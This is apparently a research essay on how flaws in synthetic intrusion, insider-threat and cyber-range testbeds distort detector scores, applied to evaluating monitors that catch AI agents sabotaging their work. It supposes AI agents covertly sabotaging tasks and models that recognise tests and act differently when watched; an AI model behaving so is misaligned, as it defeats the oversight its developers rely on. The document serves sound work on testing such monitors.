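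The same strict method gave 0.949 on a version of the dataset that other researchers had corrected. Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected version, which may have made the task easier, but the size of the improvement suggests that errors in the original data had lowered the detectors' scores. Flaws in a testbed can therefore make a detector look worse as well as better, and in this case the shuffled test had hidden them.

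A good score on one dataset did not guarantee a good score on the next. Campos trained detectors on the 2017 data and tested them on the 2018 data, which came from a different network but largely the same attack tools. One detector's alarms were correct 99.6% of the time, but it found only 23.5% of the attack records. Some detectors were surprisingly good at recognising a kind of web attack in the 2018 data, even though the records summarise only such things as size and timing and leave out the content that would identify the attack. Campos suspects an artifact of how the dataset's makers simulated the attack, but did not test this.

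*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a recent dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack records came from one machine. The dataset's makers had also recorded each category in a separate period, so a record's timestamp was a strong clue to its label. Giving one detector the timestamps raised the average of its F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic from 92.6% to 99.3%.

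Hiding the machines' addresses from the detectors made almost no difference, even though the single attacking machine looks like an equally bad flaw. Removing port numbers and protocol details as well raised most detectors' scores on new recordings by about four percentage points, which suggests that the detectors had been relying on quirks of the testbed. The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores varied by more than that between the three random splits of the data. Roy and Minu could see from the data which clues were available, but they had to remove clues to learn which ones the detectors used.

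Real traffic would avoid many of these artifacts, but researchers often do not know which parts of it are attacks. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes this problem with MAWIFlow, a 2025 dataset of real traffic, and finds that most other benchmarks still rely on synthetic or testbed traffic. Lincoln Laboratory faced the same choice between real and synthetic traffic in 1998.

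### Monitors scored only on synthetic sessions

A developer who scores an AI monitor only on synthetic sessions should distrust both of its error rates. The monitor may catch sabotage by some incidental difference between the sessions with sabotage and those without, and it may raise few false alarms because invented work is tidier than real work. Both effects make the monitor look better than it is, although the corrected CICIDS2017 data shows that a testbed's flaws can occasionally make a detector look worse than it is.

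The comparison with the DARPA tests is closest for monitors trained on testbed sessions. Mahoney and Chan thought the artifacts might matter little to detectors that search for signatures of known attacks, because these detectors do not learn what normal traffic looks like. A language model that reviews sessions without this training has not learned the testbed's quirks either, but its developers may fit it to those quirks if they keep adjusting its instructions or alarm threshold until the score improves. Tidy background activity can reduce false alarms for any monitor. Sabotage may be harder to detect than most of the DARPA attacks, because an AI agent has legitimate access to the systems it works on.

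As a simple check based on the one-byte detector, developers can test whether a trivial feature, such as session length or file-naming style, is enough to separate harmful sessions from harmless ones. If it is, a sophisticated monitor's high score is not evidence that it recognises sabotage until they have removed the feature and tested again. A negative result is less informative, since a monitor might combine several clues that nobody thought to try. Developers can also follow Campos and keep all sessions from one scenario in either the training set or the test set, so that a monitor never trains on near-copies of its test sessions.

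Real sessions are most useful for measuring false alarms. A developer can run the monitor on ordinary production work and have people examine what it flags, which requires no sabotage. The share of sabotage that the monitor catches is harder to measure because there may be few or no real examples. The developer can add staged sabotage to the real sessions, but if every harmful session is staged and every harmless one is real, the monitor may be detecting the staging rather than the sabotage. This is a serious possibility because Li and colleagues found that models can tell records of tests from records of real use.

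Mahoney and Chan's mixture still contained the simulated background traffic, so some of the artificial traffic in it was harmless. Developers of a sabotage testbed can likewise include harmless sessions staged in the same way as the harmful ones. If the monitor flags the harmless staged sessions much more often than real work, it is probably reacting to the staging.

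## Insider-threat detectors in invented and real offices

An insider threat is harm from someone an organisation already trusts, such as an employee who steals designs, commits fraud or sabotages a system. This is the closest human case to an AI agent sabotaging its work. Researchers have tested insider-threat detectors both on a wholly invented office and on a real one with scripted harm added to its records.

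*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) explains why insiders are hard to detect. They have permission to use the systems they abuse, they are extremely rare, and harm is only a small part of what they do at work. Each harmful act might be legitimate in another context. An engineer who copies a folder of designs may be stealing them or preparing for a meeting, and the facts that would settle it, such as the engineer's current project, are often in records the detector cannot access. All of this applies to an AI agent with access to a company's code.

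The parallel between insider threats and AI sabotage is weaker when it comes to how rare harm is. Employees mostly act independently, so one thief in an office of thousands is little reason to suspect the rest. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so if one sabotages a certain kind of task, the others may too. Harm could therefore be absent for months and then become common.

### An office generated from scratch

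In the early 2010s DARPA funded a programme on insider threats called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). Real corporate records raised legal and ethical problems, so the programme also commissioned invented ones. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the software that generated them. It directly wrote the logs that sensors on every workstation in a large organisation might have recorded over 500 days, without having simulated employees open real applications.

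The generator first built a network of relationships from friendships, departments and projects, then assigned computers, files and printers to people. Each employee had a fixed personality, a set of interests and a level of job satisfaction that could change. Changes in one part of the simulation could affect others. For example, if an employee's colleagues lost their jobs, the employee became less satisfied and less punctual, which changed the times they logged on. The generator filled emails and web pages with words, and later whole sentences, from Wikipedia articles on each employee's interests.

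Counter-intelligence experts helped write the malicious insiders' scenarios. In one, layoffs decimate a group, and an angry employee who remains uploads company documents to an online storage service for personal gain. The generator produced the insiders' activity in the same form as everyone else's and recorded which of it was harmful, so the labels are correct by construction.

### Choosing what to make realistic

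Glasser and Lindauer argue that synthetic data is generally realistic only in the ways that someone specified, built in and tested. Which features need to be realistic depends on the system that will use the data. A census office testing software that reads handwriting can fill the forms with nonsense, as long as the writing is in the right boxes. If the software also checks whether the answers are consistent with each other, the invented households have to be plausible.

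Testing a detector on invented logs can confirm that it picks out the 0.1% of employees who use removable drives most, but it cannot show whether those employees are more likely to be thieves. Any such link is in the data only because the designers put it there, so a high score means that the detector finds insiders who behave as the designers imagined.

The designers had no comparable real records, so they chose most of the numbers ad hoc. They added some inconsistencies on purpose, but Glasser and Lindauer found the invented data far cleaner than the real data that ADAMS later used, and the real flaws were in different places. Adding one kind of realism could also remove another. The friendships alone followed several mathematical patterns known from real social networks, but the office's communications no longer followed them once reporting lines and project teams also shaped who talked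 to whom.

### Seventy insiders or five

The data, usually called the CERT dataset after the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, became the standard benchmark in the field. Of its several versions, version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, while version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used the dataset and found that nearly half relied on version 4.2 and less than a quarter on version 6.2. They call the resulting scores a "performance bubble". The dataset's makers had warned in *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, the file that comes with version 4.2, that the amount of red-team data was unrealistically high.

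The earlier example detector, which flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones, would flag 63 insiders and about 9 innocent users on version 4.2, for an F1 score of 0.89. On version 6.2 it would flag four or five insiders and about 40 innocent users, for an F1 score of 0.18.

Version 6.2, however, has only five insiders, so one more detection raises the share caught by 20 percentage points, and the data can hardly separate a good detector from a mediocre one. A dataset dense with insiders is better for measuring that share, if researchers measure false alarms separately and then work out what both rates would mean where insiders are rare.

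Glasser and Lindauer wrote each scenario by hand and say they produced relatively few truly different threats, so many of the 70 insiders repeat the same few scenarios. A researcher who splits the insiders at random may train and test a detector on near-copies, the mistake Campos found in work on network attacks. The number of distinct scenarios is a better guide to how much evidence the dataset holds than the number of insiders.

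### Scripted harm in a real company

ADAMS also collected records from a real organisation, which the researchers cannot name. Commercial monitoring software recorded the logins, file use, emails, messages, printing and browsing of about 5,500 people, a total of about 5.5 million actions a day. A red team led by CERT and independent of the detectors' developers wrote scenarios based on known cases. It then added the scripted activity to the records of real users whose normal work fit the scenario. The planted insiders made up about 0.2% of users.

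Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, describe this kind of planting as casting a drama. They wrote episodes of a fictional crime series, chose real users whose jobs and habits resembled the characters', and blended each character's actions into the data recorded from that user. Changing the cast or the month turned the same episode into a new test case. Researchers can therefore keep the crime constant while varying the office around it, to learn how much a detector's score depends on the background.

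Senator and his co-authors tested their detectors without knowing the scenarios, and the red team gave them the answers only after they had produced their results. In the main scenario, three employees conspire to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The data included 13 planted insiders in September 2012, active on 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day), and six in October, active on 44.

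The team ran 484 experiments with different detectors and settings. Its headline result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.979. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The team also counted how many planted days each detector placed near the top of its list, which matters more to an analyst who only has time to read the top. Two detectors from September show how much these two measures can differ.

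| Detector | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector designed for groups of thieves with a leader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector has a much higher AUC, but an analyst who read each detector's top 500 days would have found three of the 98 planted days with the general detector and 43 with the specialised one. The general detector finds more only if the analyst can read thousands of days. Jurišić and Tomičić found that later studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst must read to find an insider.

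The specialised detector may have succeeded partly because its designers and the red team had both worked from documented cases, and the red team's script happened to be a similar scheme without a clear leader. Blind testing kept the developers from fitting their detectors to the answers, but they and the red team could still share assumptions about what theft looks like.

Which detectors did badly also depended on the script. A detector that looked for unusual web use scored about as well as chance in both months (0.477 and 0.507), and Senator and colleagues attribute this to how little the planted insiders did on the web. The detector might have ranked near the top with a different script. Senator and colleagues concluded that researchers must repeat such experiments with different planted insiders.

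Young, Memory and colleagues then combined several detectors and ran them over eight months of real records. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014), they report detecting a large variety of scenarios that the developers had neither seen nor thought of. Their combined result is sounder evidence than the best of 484 results, because a company has to choose its detector before it knows which one will perform best.

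Planting can introduce simulation artifacts, but Senator and his co-authors have some evidence that their detectors did not depend on them. Before they knew what the red team's scripts contained, they identified the features that most distinguished the planted days, and those features later proved to match what the planted insiders had done. A subtler artifact could remain, because the red team added harmful acts to a user's ordinary work. A planted day may therefore be busier than a day on which a real insider has to fit the theft into the same working hours. The general detector did best when it compared each day with the same person's other days, and that comparison would pick up an unusually busy day as readily as a real change in behaviour.

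An AI agent may be harder to compare with its own past behavior than an employee is. An employee has months of habits, whereas an agent may start fresh each session on an unrelated task. A developer would have to compare sessions on similar tasks instead.

### The insiders nobody knows about

Senator and colleagues treated all the real activity as innocent. This assumption is reasonable because malicious insiders are rare, but nobody could check it against a list of true cases. If a real thief had been responsible for three of the 48 unplanted days in the general detector's top 50, the detector would have been right about five days but credited with only two.

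An error of that size would barely change the false alarm rate for the whole company, because there are so many innocent days. It matters at the top of the list, where a good detector should put any real thieves, because it lowers the detector's score for correctly flagging them. The test also doesn't count any real thief whom all the detectors missed.

People could investigate the employees a detector ranks highest, but privacy rules make this difficult for researchers. The ADAMS team worked in a closed facility with disguised user names, and it lacked the personnel records and project assignments that might have explained an employee's unusual activity on a given day.

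The CERT dataset avoids these problems, since every label is right, nobody's privacy is at stake, and any researcher can repeat a colleague's experiment or find fault with it. But its false alarms come from invented employees. Real records give a more realistic count of false alarms, though the share of insiders caught still depends on a script. CERT's experts were involved in the scripts for both the invented office and the real one, so even if a detector caught the same share of insiders in each, this would not be independent evidence that it catches real thieves.

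A developer who plants scripted sabotage among an AI agent's real sessions also has to assume that the other sessions contain no sabotage. This assumption is more awkward here, because the developer may be trying to find out whether the agent ever sabotages its work. But unlike an employer, the developer is free to read everything the agent did in a flagged session before counting it as a false alarm.

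### Moving a detector to another office

ADAMS had both kinds of data, so it could have trained a detector on the invented office and tested it on the real one. Neither Glasser and Lindauer nor Senator and his co-authors report such a test. The invented logs are cleaner, so we might expect the detector to raise more false alarms on the real ones, but we can't tell how many more.

*Chimera* (2025) includes a related test of transfer from one synthetic dataset to another. It used language models to play 20 employees each at a games company, a financial firm and a medical institution for a simulated month. The agents held meetings, planned their days and used real software tools. Some were instructed to carry out one of 15 attacks modelled on real incidents, so the logs can be used to test a monitor, but they don't show whether a model would choose to do harm.

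Four detectors that had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96 when trained and tested on CERT data scored only about 0.46 or 0.47 on Chimera's logs. Three of the four found every attack, but only 30% of their alarms and 30% of their overall decisions were correct, which is possible only if they flagged everything and 30% of the test cases were attacks. These three failed completely to transfer, and their F1 scores would have been far lower in an office where attacks are rare. The failure may reflect differences in how the two datasets represent a working day as much as any difficulty in recognising the attacks.

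Training on Chimera's own logs helped, but the same four detectors still scored only 0.69 to 0.82. *Chimera* presents the lower scores as a sign of a more challenging and realistic benchmark. The scores do show that the benchmark is harder, but they don't establish that it is more realistic, because a dataset can be hard for reasons unrelated to real offices.

Five security experts also rated samples of log entries for realism from 1 to 5. On average, they gave Chimera 4.20, CERT 1.78, and a dataset recorded from real people in a competition 4.25. But Chimera's invented staff may have repeated themselves more than the real people did. *Chimera* reports a "complexity" of 78% for its own logs and 22% for those of the real people, and takes the higher figure to mean more varied behaviour. Unless its formula is misprinted, a higher figure means that a log can be compressed further, which normally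 indicates more repetition.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tests language models on system log messages that a language model wrote, 1% of them showing insider activity. That share is closer to real conditions than the share in version 4.2 of the CERT data. However, a model might spot suspicious messages written by another model more easily than the traces of a real theft, and only tests on real logs could settle whether it does.

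Simulated employees' work habits also depend on which model plays them. With the same instructions, *Chimera*'s employees finished work at 19:01 on average when Google's Gemini played them, at 19:48 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and at 22:47 with DeepSeek's model. The DeepSeek employees sometimes stayed until midnight, apparently because they kept revising documents that they could not agree were finished. A detector trained on their activity would treat working on files late every night as normal.

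## Building a realistic exercise: Cyber Forge 11 and simulated users

Designers can finish a synthetic dataset before anyone looks at it, but participants in a live exercise spend days typing commands into the network and writing to its simulated staff, and they expect sensible responses. No designer can make everything realistic. The CERT group at Carnegie Mellon University, which also produced the insider-threat dataset, has published a detailed account of how it decides which details matter.

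### The five parts of R-EACTR

By 2017 the group had delivered more than 125 exercises to over 8,000 participants from the US Department of Defense, and the most common request in their feedback was for more realism. A report on one large exercise noted that some tools differed from those the teams used in real operations. After a smaller exercise, a participant said the team's dealings with outside organisations had been unrealistic. Dobson, Podnar and colleagues (2017), in *R-EACTR*, turned such comments into a framework that calls for a realistic environment, adversary, communications, tactics and roles. They believe that neglecting any one of the five can make the whole exercise feel unrealistic. For example, a team may face a convincing attacker but gain little if it cannot respond with the tactics it would really use.

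The worked example is Cyber Forge 11, a September 2016 exercise for a US Army cyber protection team, which defends military networks. The team's 21 members had to defend a simulated base's network while the exercise's staff attacked it.

The environment includes the room, the network and the pressure on the team. The team wore uniforms, worked in a familiar conference room at its home station, and kept its usual meals and physical training. The virtual network linked a forward base to regional and national network centres and to a simulated internet. It had hundreds of user accounts, and software on the workstations simulated users by logging in, sending emails and editing documents. To create pressure, the staff demanded a briefing on the second afternoon and sent a rapid series of attacks and intelligence reports on the fourth day.

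Designers specify the attackers' money, people and technology as well as their attacks. Cyber Forge 11 had two groups of attackers. One was a separatist army with help from a hostile neighbouring state, and the other was a crime family that had grown rich from attacks on banks and had recently hired mercenary hackers. These backgrounds gave the team a plausible reason for each attack.

The team communicated through its normal channels, talking face to face, using chat, email and shared files, and sending formal requests for information to outside organisations through a web application. Dobson and colleagues recommend particular care with outside communications, because the staff can use them to send orders and reports that steer the team without interrupting the story.

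In the designers' experience, tactics are the hardest part to model correctly, because teams with the same official list of tasks carry them out very differently. The designers studied the team's roster to make sure the exercise would use everyone's skills. They then chose tasks from the unit's official list and prepared an event to trigger each one.

The team's members kept their normal jobs, while actors played the attackers, the network's owner, intelligence units and technical support. The white team controlled the timing, followed the team's progress and changed the planned events to suit that team's strengths and weaknesses.

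That flexibility is useful for training, but the army also used Cyber Forge exercises to assess its teams. If the staff make events easier for a struggling team, nobody can fairly compare its results with a stronger team's. Researchers would have the same problem if they adjusted a sabotage testbed's scenario while an AI agent was working. Cyber Forge 11 also included enough events to require every skill in the team, which an ordinary week on a real network might not do.

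The evidence for R-EACTR is the designers' observations and feedback from participants in about 30 exercises. Team leaders said the exercises became more valuable as they became more realistic, and participants became more engaged. Dobson and colleagues did not measure whether the teams later defended real networks better, and research on flight and medical simulators gives reason to doubt that added realism always helps people learn. Feedback is more reliable for finding specific faults than for judging how much people learned. A defender who says the exercise had the wrong tools is probably right, even if the right tools would not have taught the team more.

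### Adjustable fidelity

Realism costs money, so Dobson and colleagues look for the cheapest exercise that is realistic enough to have the desired training effect. Hwang and Bush apply similar reasoning to each part of a range. Their principle of "tunable fidelity" is that operators should be able to choose the "right fidelity in the right place at the right time". They found that operators tended to set the whole range to the level its most demanding part required, which was expensive and made the range harder to change. They wanted to let operators replace unimportant parts with simple models, but in 2015 no tool could connect a statistical model to realistic network traffic.

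A range also needs data to drive it, such as emails, web requests and server replies. Hwang and Bush compare four kinds of source for this data. "Dynamism" here is how much a source's output can vary with the situation.

| Source | What it does | Realism | Dynamism | Complexity | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Gives a fixed reply to any request | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fuzzer | Sends many random variations of correctly formatted messages | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
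| Simulator | Generates activity from a model of how people or systems behave | High | High | High | Low |
| Replayer | Plays back recorded real activity | High | Low | Low | High |

Stubs take little effort to build, and developers use them to check that one system can exchange data with another. Fuzzers take more work because they have to follow the rules of each format. They expose bugs well, but their messages are mostly meaningless, so Hwang and Bush advise against using them in exercises. Simulators take the most work because their designers need to understand everyone and everything in the scenario, and experts have to check the model. Replayers save work by reusing traffic recorded on a real network, but long recordings take up a lot of storage and are hard to play back at full speed.

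A recording is lifelike but cannot respond to the exercise. If a defender disconnects a machine, the recording still contains everything that machine sent afterwards. Hwang and Bush therefore recommend replayers mainly for testing systems that only need to observe, such as intrusion detectors, and as a source of information for building better simulators.

The same distinction should apply to AI testbeds, although this is an inference. A monitor that reads finished sessions only observes, so a developer can test it on recordings of real work. An agent needs files that change when it edits them and colleagues who respond to what it asks. Recordings are also inadequate if the monitor can interrupt a session, because they don't show what the agent would have done after the interruption.

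### Instruments that do not disturb the test

A range needs sensors to record what happens, but sensors use processing power, memory and network capacity. Hwang and Bush give the example of measuring processor use during an operation that lasts a few milliseconds, where a sensor has to take readings so often that it may interfere with the computer's normal working. They recommend giving each machine a second network card, connected to a separate network for the staff's commands and file transfers. Tools that set up the machines can use more resources, because the staff normally need them only before and after a test.

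An attack can also disturb the instruments. A sensor that measures processor use may become unreliable when an attacker has used up the processor's capacity. When the goal is to learn whether a service survived the attack, Hwang and Bush suggest a simple "heartbeat", a regular check that the service is still running.

A sensor that interferes little with an exercise may miss some of the activity. Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, added a network sensor to Cyber Yankee 2025, a two-week exercise for National Guard units in New England. The sensor ran on its own virtual machine and received copies of the traffic, so it put little burden on the machines in the exercise. But the copying worked only intermittently, and the sensor collected less data than planned.

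The tools used to run an exercise can also reveal that it is a test. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) describes a program developed at Airbus to simulate people using office computers. Installing control software on a computer gives an attacker a clue and leaves traces in the logs that researchers later use to train detectors, so the program runs outside the computer. It recognises buttons and text in images of the screen and sends mouse movements and keystrokes, with random variations to make them look less mechanical.

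In Cyber Forge 11, the observer sat openly in the same room as the team and gave feedback during the exercise. Soldiers who have come to practise can work with an assessor beside them, but an AI agent being tested for covert sabotage must not know that it is being watched, and an equivalent observer would reveal this.

### GHOSTS and its simulated staff

Machines running simulated users can make up most of an exercise network. At Cyber Yankee, each of the four defending teams had about 200 virtual machines, and all but about a dozen were workstations running simulated users to create background activity.

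*GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes the software that the CERT group built for this purpose. Each GHOSTS user combines a program that acts on a computer with a character whose job and aims determine what the program does. The characters can browse the web, type commands, write documents, email each other or do nothing for a while. GHOSTS visits websites through the computer's installed browser rather than sending web requests directly, because its designers expect players to notice shortcuts.

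Designers also control each character's "knowledge horizon", which includes what the character knows, what it could realistically know, and how much of the exercise has passed and how much remains. A character can learn more as events happen and other characters send messages. For example, a simulated accountant should not mention a stolen file before anyone has discovered the theft.

Friendly, neutral and hostile characters all run on the same software, so players should not be able to identify the hostile ones by how the software works. This avoids a fault of the DARPA tests, where most attacks came from a dedicated machine and some detectors registered the difference.

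The CERT group used GHOSTS in three Cyber Forge exercises between December 2017 and April 2018, with about 100 simulated users. The simulated users were too active in the first week, and the designers slowed them down after feedback from participants and observers. Updyke and colleagues reported about 1.7 million user actions and 3.7 million exchanges in which the software collected instructions or returned results. The designers had to hide these control exchanges from the players, even though there were more than two for every simulated action.

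Of the 62 participants, 22 answered a survey afterwards. Exercises with higher ratings for realism also had higher ratings for training value. This is weak evidence that GHOSTS improved training, because there were only three exercises, none of them ran without GHOSTS for comparison, and the same people gave both ratings.

GHOSTS is still in use. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes an industrial testbed in which it simulates people in five roles, including ordinary office workers and engineers who email each other. Newer software gives trainers more control, but not necessarily better evidence of realism. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) presents a European platform whose simulated users follow a timetable that trainers can change during an exercise, but leaves quantitative validation of the platform to future work.

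Writing believable messages was a serious obstacle until recently. Dey and colleagues trained a small language model on 35,000 emails, but only about 20% of the emails it generated were usable, and those needed minor edits. Today's models write far better, so the harder problem is probably keeping hundreds of messages consistent with one office and its history.

Simulated staff may also behave too well. Dey and colleagues observe that security datasets contain few legitimate users who do suspicious things, such as scanning the network or plugging a USB stick into a sensitive computer. They want future versions of their software to include administrators who ignore procedures. Including them would make false alarm counts more realistic.

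### Measuring whether simulated users look human

Range designers mostly judge simulated users by asking the people in the exercise. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how realistic simulated users are with a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. They recorded connections on a university network during three academic terms. Five experts, including network administrators, labelled desktop and laptop computers as human and devices such as printers, servers and thermostats as non-human. The researchers divided each device's day into one-minute intervals and trained a separate classifier for each term to label the whole day as human or non-human. The inputs included the number, length and size of connections, but not the devices' addresses.

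The classifiers were right 93.9% of the time in autumn, 97.0% in summer and 95.4% in spring. Non-human devices outnumbered human ones, but this does not explain the high accuracy, because averaging the accuracy for the two groups gives similar figures. However, Lamp and colleagues describe balancing the two groups across the training and test data, not keeping all of a device's days in one or the other. The classifiers may therefore have trained on other days from the devices they were tested on, which could make the task easier.

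Lamp and colleagues next applied the classifiers to simulated users from a different program, the Human plugin for Caldera, MITRE's system for automating cyber exercises. A score above 0.5 meant that a day's activity looked more human than not. With the plugin's default settings, average scores were between 0.24 and 0.31. The researchers then made the simulated users stop for an hour after a random number of tasks, as a person might for lunch or a meeting, and average scores rose on all three classifiers.

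The low scores are a useful warning, but their cause is less certain. The classifiers had learned to distinguish laptops from devices like printers and thermostats, not people from simulated people. The simulated users ran on 14 virtual machines with a server operating system, and the researchers had removed the activities that needed Windows. Some of the gap may therefore come from the machines rather than their users' behaviour. Activity in the early hours also strongly influenced the classifier that the researchers examined most closely, and they attribute this to automatic software updates.

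One of that classifier's three most influential inputs was the amount of data the sensor had missed. That amount might reflect how people use a network or how well the sensor could record different parts of the building. Until someone retests the classifier without that input, nobody can be sure that it is measuring human behaviour alone.

The breaks are a sensible addition because people take them. But Lamp and colleagues chose the change after studying how the classifier worked, and then used the same classifiers to judge it. A higher score shows that the simulated users have become more like the university's laptops in the ways the classifiers measure. The experiment did not test whether a person in an exercise, or a detector trained on it, would benefit.

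Few cyber ranges seem to prioritise realistic traffic. Lamp and colleagues put the share at about 8% of surveyed ranges, citing *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020). This figure is only a rough guide, because it may come from the review's count of teams. In that count, 9% of ranges had a "grey team" that carried out harmless activity alongside the red and blue teams, but a range can also generate harmless traffic without one.

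### Counterparts in a sabotage testbed

Cashman and colleagues argue that ranges are good places to test AI tools, because the tools can fail safely while their future users watch. Their own trial involved a network sensor, not an AI agent, and produced practical lessons and participants' comments but no measure of performance. None of these range designers set out to test whether an agent would sabotage its work, so the table adapts their choices to that purpose and marks how much of each adaptation is inference.

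| Design choice in a range | Counterpart in a sabotage testbed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Files: accounts and documents that fit the organisation | Code and shared folders with a believable history, including mistakes and abandoned work | Inference, though Dey and colleagues note that missing browsing history and other traces can reveal an unused computer |
| Colleagues: characters with jobs and limited knowledge | Simulated staff who answer messages, know only what their job would tell them and are sometimes away | *Chimera* shows that language models can play such staff; the benefit for sabotage tests is inference |
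| Tickets: orders and requests through normal channels | Written work requests with earlier discussion, some of which change while the agent is working | Inference |
| Tool failures: services that work intermittently | Timeouts, failed builds and missing permissions, about as often as in production | Inference |
| Logs: sensors that use few resources and stay out of sight | Records that the testbed makes outside the agent's workspace, in the same format as production logs | The need to limit disturbance carries over directly; the matching format is inference |

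Some of R-EACTR's choices have no obvious counterpart in AI control tests. A familiar room or a uniform makes no difference to an AI agent that works through text. The agent's surroundings are the files, messages and tool responses it reads, so a designer can spend the whole budget on making those realistic. Tactics still matter if people review the monitor's alarms, because a reviewer with an hour for each alarm may catch sabotage that a busy one would miss. The test should give reviewers the time and procedures they would have in production.

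Tool failures need particular care. In a real company, a failed build usually has a cause that someone can find in the logs, and a colleague may already have complained about it. In a sandbox, a tool may fail only because the designers cut off the internet, which is a simulation artifact. Realistic failures also make false-alarm measurements fairer, because an agent that tries several ways around a broken tool may look suspicious even though it is only working on its task.

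Adjustable fidelity is harder to apply to an agent than to a team of soldiers with a fixed list of tasks. A designer might reasonably use a stub for a payroll system unrelated to the agent's work, but if the agent opens it and gets the same reply to every request, the stub may reveal that the whole office is fake. Developers could examine records of production work to see which systems agents consult, build those in detail, and check after each test whether the agent encountered a stub.

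Testbed designers could also improve on PHASE by training a classifier on testbed and production sessions rather than on a substitute such as laptops and printers. Anthropic's researchers have taken a related approach by asking AI models to judge whether transcripts look real. A classifier would be most useful for finding differences that the designers had overlooked. They would still have to decide whether each difference could affect the result, since a difference in how the testbed records the time may matter much less than a colleague who never replies.

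## Locked Shields and Pentagon exercises: what rules and time limits hide

An exercise can give misleading results even on a network indistinguishable from the real one if the attackers have too little time or skill, or have orders to do no damage. This has happened in two long-running series of military exercises. NATO holds Locked Shields on a large cyber range, while the US Department of Defense lets red teams attack the live networks its forces use every day. Cyber Forge 11's designers listed a realistic adversary and a realistic environment as separate requirements, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that the adversary can be much harder to provide.

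### Locked Shields in 2012 and 2026

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, has organised Locked Shields every year since 2010. In 2012 nine blue teams each defended about 25 virtual machines for a few days, while a red team of about 40 people attacked all nine teams. The organisers deliberately left flaws in the machines, which the blue teams had to find and repair before the red team used them.

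Teams lose points when an attack succeeds, but they also have to keep their services running, so they cannot win by switching everything off. Some staff form a user simulation team and play ordinary people who need the systems for their work. They can judge whether a service is usable, whereas an automatic check may detect only that it responds. The role still existed in 2026, when the Hungarian military news site defence.hu reported that a joint Hungarian-Korean team had done especially well at keeping its systems usable for these simulated users.

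This makes a good contest, but it differs from defending a real network. Real networks seldom have so many flaws, and nobody plants them for the defenders to find. The blue teams did not build their networks and have little time to learn them. The red team has to treat all the blue teams alike to keep the competition fair, whereas a real attacker can pick the weakest victim. The defenders also know when the attacks will start.

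By 2026 the exercise imitated much more of a country. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes a new election system alongside the existing power grid and air defence. Teams took part remotely from their own countries, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosted more than half of the virtual machines. The exercise had more than 4,000 defenders in 16 blue teams and more than 8,000 attacks. The Hungarians used their own AI tools for the first time.

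The exercise still followed a contest's timetable. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026*, the teams trained and got to know the systems from 13 to 21 April, then competed on 22 and 23 April. Universities, companies and other partners had already tried out parts of the exercise in a warm-up. USTP's *Warm up for NATO CCDCOE cyber defence exercise* reports roughly 6,000 attacks in that run and says the participants contributed to the design of the main exercise. The warm-up was something like the pilot study that McHugh wanted from the DARPA evaluators, and it should reveal broken systems and impossible tasks. But the partners also knew that attacks were coming, so it cannot show how defenders behave when they expect an ordinary day.

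The organisers also change the exercise from year to year. In 2025 they moved it to cloud-based infrastructure and introduced a scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). These changes keep the training up to date, but a country whose score rose that year could not conclude that its defenders had improved.

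### What expected attacks do to a detection rate

More than 8,000 attacks on 16 teams is about 500 per team, or about one every two and a half minutes if the red team spread them evenly over two ten-hour days. At that rate, a team can sensibly treat anything odd as hostile, but in an ordinary office the same event is far more likely to be a broken script or a colleague working late.

False alarms can change the detection rate even if the attacks, the network and the software stay the same. Suppose a program raises an alarm for 90% of attacks. During an exercise, the team investigates every alarm and recognises each real attack, so it catches 90% of attacks. In an office where nearly all alarms are false, the same people may have time to investigate only one alarm in ten. If they choose at random, they will catch 9% of attacks.

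The attacks in an exercise also affect each other. A team that catches one will be on guard for the next and may have learned something about the attackers' tools, so 500 attacks on one team provide much less evidence than 500 attacks on teams that suspected nothing. But a team dealing with several attacks at once may miss one that it would have caught if it had come alone. A detection rate from Locked Shields could therefore be too high or too low for an ordinary network, and it would be hard to tell which.

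None of this matters much for training, since defenders who might see one serious attack in a year get to practise on hundreds, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the same format to measure detection. People who review an AI monitor's alarms during a test are in a similar position to these defenders, because they know some sessions contain sabotage. A fairer test would mix a few staged sessions into the reviewers' normal work over several months, with their consent but without telling them when.

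### Attacks that stop short of damage

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to Congress and the head of the department on whether military systems work in realistic conditions. Since fiscal 2003, which began in October 2002, the office's duties have included assessing cybersecurity during major exercises. Red teams attack the networks of a combatant command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. The command really uses these networks, so there is no question of whether they look realistic.

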